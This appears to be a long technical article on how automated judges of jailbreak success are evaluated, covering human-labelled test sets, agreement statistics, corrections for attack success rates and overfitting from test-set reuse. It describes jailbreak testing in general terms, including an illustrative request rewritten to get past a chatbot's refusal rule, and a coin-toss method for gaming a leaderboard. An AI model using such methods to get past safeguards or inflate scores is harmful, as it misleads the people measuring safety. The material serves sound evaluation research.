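# Saturated benchmarks for AI safety evaluators and their replacements

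## What safety evaluators are and how they are tested

A safety evaluator is an automated judge or classifier that labels an AI model's response, or a prompt sent to a model, as harmful or not. Evaluators are mainly used to test language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that people or other models write to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The model that produces the responses is called the target model. One study can produce thousands of responses, and having experts read them all would be too slow and expensive, so an evaluator labels them and people read a sample at most. Some companies also run an evaluator inside a live product to block harmful prompts or responses, and an evaluator used this way is called a guard model.

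Most published numbers about jailbreaks depend on an evaluator. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that attack papers use evaluators to compute success rates, defence papers use them to measure robustness, and benchmarks use them to rank models. Researchers therefore test evaluators on fixed sets of responses that people have already labelled. Many evaluators now score near the maximum on these sets, as do some target models on fixed jailbreak tests. Such a score may mean that the system is very good, or that the test has become too easy or too familiar to separate a good system from a better one.

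### From request to verdict

Suppose a magicians' society runs a chatbot and forbids it to reveal how tricks work. A tester checks the rule with the request "Explain how the vanishing-coin trick is done." The chatbot declines. The tester then rewrites the request to get around the rule, and the chatbot replies, "Of course! The vanishing coin is all about confidence. Hold the coin up, keep the audience looking at your face, and with one practised movement make it disappear." The evaluator is given the original request and this reply, and judges whether the chatbot gave the trick away.

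Most people would say that it did not, because the chatbot agreed to help but explained almost nothing. Such replies cause much of the difficulty in evaluating jailbreaks.

Real tests follow the same path. In HarmBench, a widely used jailbreak test, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out three steps: an attack method turns a harmful request into test prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier marks each answer 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The attack success rate is the average of those marks:

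ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(xᵢ′, y)

Here N is the number of test prompts, xᵢ′ is the target model's answer to prompt i, y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and c is the classifier's mark. The evaluator is part of the definition, so changing c can change the attack success rate even if every answer stays the same.

### Four ways to reach a verdict

The oldest method is refusal-phrase matching. A short program searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. The magicians' chatbot never apologised, so phrase matching would count its response as a successful jailbreak. The method takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, but it measures whether a response is worded like a refusal more than whether it is harmful.

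Trained classifiers are language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. To build the HarmBench classifier, Mazeika and colleagues first adjusted the instructions for GPT-4 until its verdicts closely matched human labels. They then trained a smaller open model, Llama 2 13B, to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they collected about 10,000 to 15,000 new responses and added those on which the two models disagreed to the training data. Meta's Llama Guard models are also trained classifiers.

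A third approach skips the training and gives a general chat model written instructions for judging. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which Gemini 3 Flash reads a response and returns "jailbroken" or "not" with a brief reason. This approach is easy to set up and to move to a newer model. One drawback is that the judging model may refuse to handle the material. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, found that Llama-3-8B often declined to act as a judge, and used the 70B version with a custom prompt instead.

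Rubric and decomposition methods break the verdict into smaller questions. Under the rubric that comes with StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, a refusal scores zero. For any other response, a judging model rates how convincing and how specific it is, and the ratings are combined into a score between 0 and 1. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits the harmful request itself into at most five weighted sub-questions. It discards irrelevant sentences from the response, matches the rest to the sub-questions, and scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A weighted total of 0.25 or less counts as a failed jailbreak.

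The coin trick might yield three sub-questions: where the coin goes (weight 0.5), which hand movement hides it (0.3) and how the magician holds the audience's attention (0.2). The chatbot's reply doesn't address the first two and scores 0.75 on the third, so its total is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which counts as a failure. JailMeter, an evaluator from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), handles the same problem differently. It extracts the passages that bear on the original request, refines the extract over several rounds, and judges only what remains.

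An evaluator that splits its task into smaller ones still depends on the underlying model. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in most of their system, GPT-4.1 refused so many of the small tasks that agreement between the two versions fell to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts. Agreement was 0.94 when they used GPT-4o mini instead.

### Checking an evaluator against people

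To test an evaluator, researchers collect responses, have several people label each one, and usually take the majority label as the reference. They then run the evaluator on the same responses and calculate how often its label matches the reference. Papers report this share, called agreement, more often than any other number, but it is an incomplete measure of the evaluator's performance.

Chu and colleagues ran refusal-phrase matching on 400 labelled responses. Their percentages convert into these counts:

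| | People: jailbreak succeeded | People: jailbreak failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: success | 248 | 45 | 293 |
| Evaluator: failure | 7 | 100 | 107 |
| Total | 255 | 145 | 400 |

The evaluator matched people on 348 of the 400 responses, an agreement of 87.0%. Four other measures come from the same table:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that people also call harmful: 248 of 293, or 84.6%.
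- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the evaluator flags: 248 of 255, or 97.3%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the evaluator flags: 45 of 145, or 31.0%. (Chu and colleagues give 11.3%, because they divide by all 400 items.)
- The attack success rate is 293 of 400, or 73.3%, if one believes the evaluator. By the human labels it is 255 of 400, or 63.8%.

An evaluator can agree with people nearly nine times in ten, miss almost no successful jailbreaks, and still overstate the attack success rate by almost ten percentage points. False positives raise the measured rate and missed jailbreaks lower it, so if the two balance, the overall rate is correct even though many individual verdicts are wrong.

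Agreement also depends on the test set. Chao and colleagues tried phrase matching on 300 labelled items and found agreement of only 56.0%, with a false positive rate of 64.2%. This is likely because their set includes 100 harmless prompts with ordinary answers, which phrase matching counts as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrases. Both studies used the same method, and the mix of items probably accounts for much of the gap between their results.

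### Three human-labelled sets

The HarmBench classifier validation set is the oldest of the three sets that recur in this literature. Mazeika and colleagues selected 600 responses from many target models and attack methods, using their classifier's verdicts to get both positive and negative examples. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) uses 596 of these items, each labeled by three annotators, and takes the majority label as the reference. Its figures for precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 270 of the 596 responses were labeled harmful, a prevalence of 45%. The set is not an independent test of the HarmBench classifier, because Mazeika and colleagues tuned GPT-4's instructions on these labels before training the classifier to copy GPT-4.

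The table above is based on the JailbreakQR dataset. Chu and colleagues took 260 harmful questions from two earlier benchmarks, applied five attack methods, and collected 4,160 responses from four target models: Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They drew 400 responses at random, including refusals. Three annotators classified each one, giving 145 failed, 138 partially successful and 117 successful jailbreaks. Most comparisons need a yes or no label, so Chu and colleagues count partial successes as successes. By that count, 64% of the responses are successful jailbreaks, but more than half of those are only partial successes.

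Huang and colleagues built JailMeter-Eva as a harder test for safety evaluators. They wrote 60 harmful questions, applied 11 attack methods to each, and sent the resulting 660 prompts to GPT-4o mini. They discarded every response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I apologize", reasoning that almost any evaluator gets those right. Of the 330 responses they labelled, 73 (22%) were successful attacks. With so few successes, agreement with human labels is a poor measure of how well an evaluator detects them. An evaluator that called every response a failure would agree with the human labels 77.9% of the time. Huang and colleagues report exactly this result for a method built on Llama Guard, which caught none of the 73 successes.

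The sets also define success differently. HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tries to do what was asked, even if the resulting code has errors, but it excludes vague or very short attempts. JailMeter-Eva requires a complete, clear answer. Suppose the chatbot had properly explained how to hide the coin in one hand but not how to get rid of it afterwards. Under the HarmBench rules, that would probably be a success, as it would under JailbreakQR's if partial successes count. Under JailMeter-Eva's, it would be a failure. An evaluator that matches one set perfectly must therefore lose points on another.

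Human labels are not perfectly reliable either. Chu and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators at 0.823, and Huang and colleagues found 0.86 on a sample of 100 items, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Mu cautions that JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva each come from a team that was also proposing an evaluator, so the set and the evaluator may share assumptions about what a jailbreak is. The same is true of HarmBench. Models from 2024 or earlier produced every response in the three sets.

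### Two different ceilings

People may call a safety benchmark "maxed out" because an evaluator agrees with human labels almost every time, or because a target model passes a jailbreak test almost every time, with an attack success rate near zero. These results describe different systems, and neither implies the other. But the target model's score depends on the evaluator's accuracy, because the evaluator decides what counts as a pass.

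In *AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-assembled jailbreaks on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither model can score higher on this test.

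The evaluator uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and the harmful details actually present, and counts the response as a success only if it passes all three thresholds. On 600 responses, it agreed with human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Those misses are not spread evenly. If they were, a jailbreak that truly worked on nine requests in ten would register at about 69% and would not count as universal. In biology, the evaluator missed a third of real successes. Spread evenly, those misses would keep even a perfect jailbreak below the 75% threshold, yet Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks there against an older model, Grok 4.3. The labelled responses also came from earlier Claude and GPT models than the two at the top. The count of zero may well reflect strong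 safeguards, but it is weaker evidence of them than a zero from an evaluator that missed very little.

Evaluators can also err by calling safe responses unsafe. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, tested eight openly available models with and without jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report that the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, and that their model judges tended to call safe responses unsafe. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list the evaluator's behaviour among the possible causes, though the three models might really be robust. The paper also leaves one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the evaluator.

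### Fixed tests and where they came from

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. In stagnation, the top systems are also too close to separate, but they score well below the ceiling. Five evaluators that agree with human labels 98 or 99% of the time would show saturation, and five at 80 or 81% would show stagnation. Evaluators can still improve on a stagnant benchmark, unless the human labels are too inconsistent for any evaluator to match.

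A static benchmark's items stay fixed after release, so developers can study them and systems can improve on them without improving elsewhere. The proposed alternative is a dynamic adversarial benchmark, in which people or models keep renewing the items by searching for ones that current systems get wrong.

Nearly all the well-known jailbreak sets are static and date from a short period. AdvBench appeared in 2023 with 520 harmful requests and scored responses by phrase matching. HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. In the HarmBench paper, Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work and showed that, under phrase matching, changing only the permitted length of a response could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They also divided their behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for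 testing, and asked researchers not to tune on the test set.

JailbreakBench, from the spring of 2024, has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Chao and colleagues took 18% of the harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a model that has learned those older sets has an advantage on JailbreakBench. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, has 313 forbidden prompts and targets empty jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a harmful request but gives no useful help.

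Researchers still use these benchmarks and graders. Huang and colleagues trained a small version of their evaluator on responses to the 520 AdvBench questions. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) chose the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as its judge after testing on 100 responses to a subset of AdvBench, where GPT-4 agreed with people 92.0% of the time and keyword matching 62.0%. *Silent Alarm* (2026) uses the StrongREJECT prompts as its sample of dangerous requests and the benchmark's fine-tuned grader to score responses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a September study of defences, compared four judges with human labels and chose the HarmBench classifier, which was 82.0% accurate in one setting and 90.0% in the other.

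## What a near-ceiling score can and cannot show

If an evaluator agrees with the human labels on 98% of a benchmark's items, it may judge jailbreaks correctly about 98% of the time. But there are four other possible explanations for the score, and several of them can be true at once.

### Five explanations for one number

If the task is solved, the evaluator recognises harmful help about as well as careful people do. It should then score about as high on responses from newer target models and responses to unfamiliar attacks, when new annotators label them without seeing its verdicts. Under each rival explanation, some change of this kind should lower the score, so researchers can tell the explanations apart by finding which change lowers it.

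A near-ceiling score may reflect easy or lopsided items. Almost any evaluator can handle flat refusals and full instructions, so a set with few replies like the magicians' chatbot's will produce high scores. A set in which nearly every item has the same label will too. These scores hold up on new items collected in the same way but fall on a harder or more balanced set. Researchers can check for both problems without new data by scoring harmful and harmless items separately and by comparing the evaluator's score with that of a crude method, such as phrase matching, on the same set. On JailMeter-Eva, where 78% of the responses are failed attacks, Mu found that JailbreakBench's evaluator agreed with people 85.5% of the time, although only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks.

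The labels and the evaluator may share assumptions. If the annotators' instructions count any willing answer as a success, and the evaluator has learned the same rule, the two will agree about the coin trick and both will be wrong. New items won't expose this error if the same people label them by the same rule. Annotators using an independently written definition might expose it, or experts who check whether a response would help anyone. Adding more evaluators is a poor substitute. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found requests on which a panel of evaluators was nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels.

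A near-ceiling score may also reflect contamination, meaning that the evaluator, or the model it runs on, saw the items during training. If so, its score should fall on new items of the same difficulty, even with the same annotators and rules, and should be higher on items that resemble the training data. *Maya a1* (2026), a paper on a decision model from outside safety, shows how to check for this by finding the most similar training item for each test item, based on overlapping five-character strings. Accuracy on the least similar items equalled overall accuracy, so there was no sign that memorising similar training items had raised the score. The check requires access to the training data and could miss paraphrases or translations of test items.

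The last explanation is adaptive overfitting, in which developers repeatedly use the set to choose between versions of the evaluator. Suppose they try 50 versions on 300 items, and each version is truly 95% accurate. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would typically make about 7 errors instead of the expected 15, and would score nearly 98% by luck. Real versions share many of their errors, which shrinks the gain, and there are theoretical limits on how far repeated use can inflate a score. Here too the score falls on new items of the same kind, but unlike with contamination, the chosen version also loses its lead over the discarded ones.

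### What chance alone can do

All of these tests check for a drop, but on a small set a drop may be due to chance. A score of 98% on 300 items means 6 errors. If the items are a random sample of the responses the evaluator will be used on, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement runs from about 95.7% to 99.1%.

That is the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends it for small tests, along with Bayesian alternatives. The more common formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of items, fails near the ceiling. It would give an evaluator with 300 correct answers out of 300 an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

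A perfect score only puts an upper bound on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An evaluator that judges 300 items correctly could therefore still have an error rate of up to 1%. For recall, only the harmful items count. JailMeter-Eva has 73, so an evaluator that caught them all might still miss 4% of similar ones.

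Suppose a second evaluator makes 12 errors on the same 300 items. It scores 96%, and a leaderboard would put it clearly below the one with 6 errors. Because both judged the same items, the comparison should use only the items that exactly one of them got wrong. This is McNemar's test, and Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, argues for using it on leaderboards. If the two evaluators share no errors, there are 18 such items, split 12 to 6. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 24% of the time. If they share five errors, the probability is 7%. It falls to 3%, below the usual 5% threshold, only if the second evaluator also got wrong all six items that the better one did.

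Kotawala's formula also implies that an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size requires about 385 items if the errors overlap completely and about 1,170 if they don't overlap at all. The three human-labelled sets described above have 330, 400 and 596 items. Even a much larger benchmark can fail to separate closely ranked models. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten were too small to resolve, or 6 after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

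Safety sets also contain groups of related items. JailMeter-Eva is built on only 60 questions, so an evaluator that misreads one question may make several errors. The intervals above assume independent items, so they are somewhat too narrow for a set like this.

### When the labels are wrong

So far the human labels have counted as the truth. Let a be the evaluator's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, the evaluator matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

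expected agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 5% of the labels wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 95%, and one that is truly 98% accurate scores 93.2%.

An evaluator that scores 99% on that set disagrees with 1% of the labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it must repeat at least four-fifths of the annotators' mistakes, and its true accuracy is between 94% and 96%. A leaderboard would rank it four points above a perfect evaluator, even though the perfect evaluator is about five points more accurate. Chance is unlikely to explain the score, since a perfect evaluator would be expected to disagree with 15 of 300 labels, and this one would disagree with only three. Another possible explanation is that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong.

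The meaning of a near-ceiling score therefore depends on e, which few benchmarks report. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that label errors average at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, shows how to estimate the ceiling for a particular set. A listener checked 197 clips and found that labels were right 99.3% of the time where two labelling sources agreed and 93.5% where they didn't. Weighting these figures by how common each case is gives an estimated ceiling of 97.1%. The best model in the paper scored 86.13%, so label errors were not what limited its score. The same check on a safety set could show whether a 98% score is above or below the ceiling.

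Human annotators and evaluators may realistically make the same mistakes about safety. When Gao had two people check responses whose harmless framing had fooled the evaluators, it also fooled one of the annotators in two of the 80 cases. If most annotators make such a mistake, it becomes the reference label, and an evaluator that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

### From a good evaluator to a wrong attack success rate

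High agreement does not guarantee a correct attack success rate, even with perfect labels and plenty of items. Gao measured the HarmBench classifier's recall at 0.974, precision at 0.835 and accuracy at 0.901 on the HarmBench validation set. These figures imply that the classifier flagged about 263 of the 270 harmful responses and 52 of the 326 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 16%.

The table compares that set with a new test of 10,000 responses, of which only 5% are harmful. The error rates are the same in both columns.

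| | Validation set | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 270 of 596 (45%) | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |
| Harmful and flagged | 263 | 487 |
| Harmless but flagged | 52 | 1,515 |
| Reported attack success rate | 52.9% | 20.0% |
| Precision | 83.5% | 24.3% |

The evaluator is no worse on the new test, but it reports four times the true rate because there are many more harmless responses for it to misclassify. A target model that never gave harmful help would still have a measured attack success rate of about 16%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which false positives and misses cancel out, which is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. Here that is 86%. The evaluator overstates any attack success rate below this, which includes the rate of nearly every well-defended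 model.

Repeated attempts make false positives a bigger problem. Many attacks try a request several times and count as successful if the evaluator flags any of the responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in K attempts as 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ, where f is the false positive rate and the errors are independent. With a false positive rate of 16% and ten attempts, the chance is 82%. Verdicts on similar responses are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but repeated attempts can evidently produce false successes against a model that always behaves safely.

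### Two ways to correct the rate

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the evaluator's precision. On the validation set, this gives 52.9% × 0.835 = 44.1%, close to the true 45%. On the new test, it gives 20.0% × 0.835 = 16.7%, more than three times the true rate.

But precision depends on prevalence as well as on the evaluator. It was 83.5% when nearly half the responses were harmful and is 24.3% when one in twenty is. Lee and colleagues show that corrections of this type go wrong whenever the labelled set and the test differ in prevalence, even if the evaluator behaves identically on both.

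Precision is still useful if people measure it on the new responses. Schwinn and colleagues did roughly this by having people label flagged responses from each attack, then multiplying each attack's success rate by its own precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this correction. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's evaluator had flagged, so the researchers could not tell from the labels how many harmful responses it had missed. In the example above, the new precision of 24.3% gives a rate of 4.9%, which is slightly too low because it also leaves out the harmful responses the evaluator missed.

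The other correction uses recall and the false positive rate, which do not depend on prevalence. If t is the true attack success rate, then:

reported rate = recall × t + false positive rate × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the new test, in percentages, the formula gives (20.02 − 15.95) / (97.41 − 15.95) = 5.0%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and states the requirement that the evaluator be better than random guessing, with recall above its false positive rate.

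The corrected figure of 5% is uncertain because the false positive rate comes from only 326 harmless items. By Lee and colleagues' formula, its 95% interval is about 0% to 9%, however many new responses the evaluator grades. More labels would narrow the interval, especially labels on harmless responses. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget implies about nine harmless items for every harmful one here, so the validation set's nearly even split is poorly suited to measuring a low attack success rate.

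It may be better to skip the correction and have people label the new responses directly. If they labelled 596 and found 5% harmful, the interval would be about 3.5% to 7.1%. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. None of the seven judging models they tried was accurate enough on this data for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

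Newer methods combine the two sources. In prediction-powered inference, researchers run the evaluator on every response, have people label a small sample of the same responses, and use the average gap between the evaluator's labels and the human labels to adjust the overall rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that a refined version of this method used the human labels more efficiently than the 1978 formula. The drawback is that people must label some of each target model's own responses.

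Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends such a correction even when the evaluator agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on raw evaluator scores produced too many false findings. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias more easily produces a significant result when there is little random noise.

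### When the error rates do not carry over

The 1978 formula recovers the true rate only if recall and the false positive rate are the same on the new responses as on the labelled ones. Researchers often have to assume this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. The paper measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and stated this assumption.

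When the true rate is low, a small change in the classifier's false positive rate between tests causes a large relative error in the corrected rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% and we correct with the HarmBench classifier's old false positive rate of 16%. If its false positive rate on the new test were 12%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%. If it were 20%, the corrected rate would be 9.7%.

There are good reasons to expect such changes, since target models differ in how they refuse and attacks alter the style of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe behaviour which evaluators often mistook for harmful. They also construct two target models with the same true attack success rate, 50%, and an evaluator that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. They differ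 despite the equal accuracy because the evaluator misses more harmful responses from the first model and raises more false alarms on the second. The same problem can put two attacks in the wrong order.

Correcting for a judging model's errors can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judging model's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any lead. This happened because the judging model could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its recall minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma, against 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by that difference, so a small value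 magnifies any mismatch between the shared error rates and the actual rates for each model. The HarmBench classifier has a difference of 0.81 on its validation set, which is comfortably large, but Fiedler's case is a reason to measure it again for each target model.

A paired design, such as Maple and colleagues' comparison of the same models with and without jailbreaks, offers some protection against false positives. If the evaluator's error rates are the same in both conditions, subtracting one rate from the other cancels the false positives, and the reported rise equals the true rise multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. The average rates they report are both below 20%, so false positives could make up much of either, and the rise is probably more reliable than either rate alone. But if jailbreaks make harmless responses look more harmful, the evaluator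 will count its additional mistakes as harm and overstate the rise.

A reported rate of zero needs the most care. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies automated judges of customer-transaction agents, argues that a 0% rate puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. This is correct when the judge's recall on those responses is unknown. If the recall is known and still applies to them, zero flags in n responses limit the true rate to about 3/(n × recall). For 1,000 responses, that limit is 0.3% at a recall of 0.974 and 1.5% at a recall of 0.2. However, the HarmBench classifier has a 16% false positive rate, so it should flag about 160 of 1,000 entirely harmless responses. If it flagged none, its error rates must have changed, and the old recall could not safely be used to calculate a limit.

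## Test-set reuse in theory and on fresh test sets

A test score is a fair estimate of an evaluator's accuracy only if the developer chose the evaluator without using the test. Developers often score a version, change it, and score it again on the same items. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics, studies how far scores can drift from true accuracy when earlier results guide later choices. In the worst case, a test set of a few hundred items quickly becomes worthless. Fresh test sets for image classifiers and records from machine learning competitions show much less harm from reuse, though for reasons that only partly apply to safety evaluators.

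### Why it matters who has seen the scores

Suppose a developer writes k evaluators and only then scores them all on n random items. Some will be lucky. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, give the standard limit on that luck:

P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential term shrinks quickly as the error bound ε grows, so a slightly larger ε offsets a much larger number of evaluators, k. Solving for ε gives a bound of order √(log k / n), where n is the number of test items. With 300 items and 95% confidence, the bound is 7.8 percentage points for one evaluator, 11.8 for 100 and 13.3 for 1,000.

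If the developer instead looks at each score before writing the next evaluator, a different draw of 300 items would have given different scores and led to different evaluators, so the limit has to cover every evaluator the developer might have written. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, and Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, count up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities after k rounds. Replacing k with that number in the formula gives an error of order √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic term, because the logarithm turns the exponent into a multiplier. A hundred times as many evaluators can then mean ten times the error, whereas the error would hardly grow if the list were fixed in advance.

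### Scoring 93% by tossing coins

This worst case is easy to reach, and Blum and Hardt demonstrate it with a method that requires no knowledge of the test items. In a small variant with simpler arithmetic, entrants in a hypothetical contest label 300 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, and the organiser reveals only each submission's overall score.

1. The contestant labels every reply by tossing a coin, submits the labels and notes the score, then repeats this k times.
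2. The contestant reverses all the labels in any submission that scored below 50%. With only two possible labels, a submission that was right on 140 replies becomes right on 160.
3. For each reply, the contestant takes the majority label across the k submissions, and submits the result.

The number of correct labels in a random submission has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Reversing the bad submissions turns each shortfall into an equal surplus, and the average surplus is √(2/π) standard deviations. The average submission is then right on this share of the replies:

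q = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

For 300 replies that is 52.3%, or about 157 correct instead of 150. Each submission is now a very weak hint about every reply. On any one reply, correct votes outnumber wrong ones by k(2q − 1) = k√(2/(πn)) on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right whenever that lead is positive, so:

score ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. With 100 submissions, the average lead is 4.6 votes and the standard deviation is 10, which gives a score of about 68%. With 1,000 submissions, the average lead is 46 votes and the standard deviation is 32, which gives about 93%. When the score is near 50%, its excess over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π, the same order as the worst case.

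| Test items | Random submissions | Best single submission, on average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 57% | 68% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 59% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 51% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 52% | 60% |

The true accuracy is still 50%, because coin tosses carry no information about new replies. Blum and Hardt simulated their version with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The final submission did well on those 4,000 and scored close to 50% on the other 8,000. Only the final submission depended on earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to overfit the leaderboard.

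### Revealing less with each score

The contestant succeeds because every score leaks a little about the labels. Two methods from 2015 reduce the leak.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout, or test set. The developer may use a training set freely but can access the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. When the developer asks for an evaluator's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both sets. If the two figures are close, the developer learns only that they are close, which is one bit of information. If they are far apart, the evaluator has overfitted to the training set, and the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added. This noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for releasing statistics that depend very little on any one record, and it prevents the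 developer from working out the labels of individual items.

This protection makes the answers less exact. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, but the guarantee holds only while the number of detected failures is at most of order n². *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives a worst-case error of about k^(1/4)/√n for k questions with added noise. Constants aside, that is 5.6 times smaller than √(k/n) for 1,000 questions.

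The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own proposal, works without adding noise. The organiser keeps each contestant's best score and privately scores each new submission. If the new score beats the old best by more than a set margin, the organiser announces it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best, and the contestant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement. With a margin of 0.05, a contestant can improve only about 20 times between 0% and 100%, which leaves far fewer possible histories for the limit to cover. In the coin-toss contest, each new record also makes the next one harder to reach, so the contestant soon stops learning anything.

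Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the leading score is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound is strong for a large competition but weak for a small benchmark. With n = 300 items and k = 1,000 submissions, the expression is 0.35, or 35 percentage points, before any constant factor.

The Ladder also hides small but real improvements. One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Suppose the best evaluator makes 12 errors on 300 items, and a new one makes 8, all on different items. The improvement is 4 items but the margin is about 4.5, so the organiser would repeat the old score. This may matter little in a big contest. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition, the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. Contestants can also weaken the method by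 opening several accounts. For contests with two labels, the 2015 paper *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Ten years of ImageNet and 120 competitions

If ordinary research resembled the coin-toss contest, the most popular benchmarks would have stopped working long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two that researchers had competed on for almost a decade: CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They built new test sets from the original image sources, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

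On fresh test sets, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet models. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and chance could account for only about one point of that drop.

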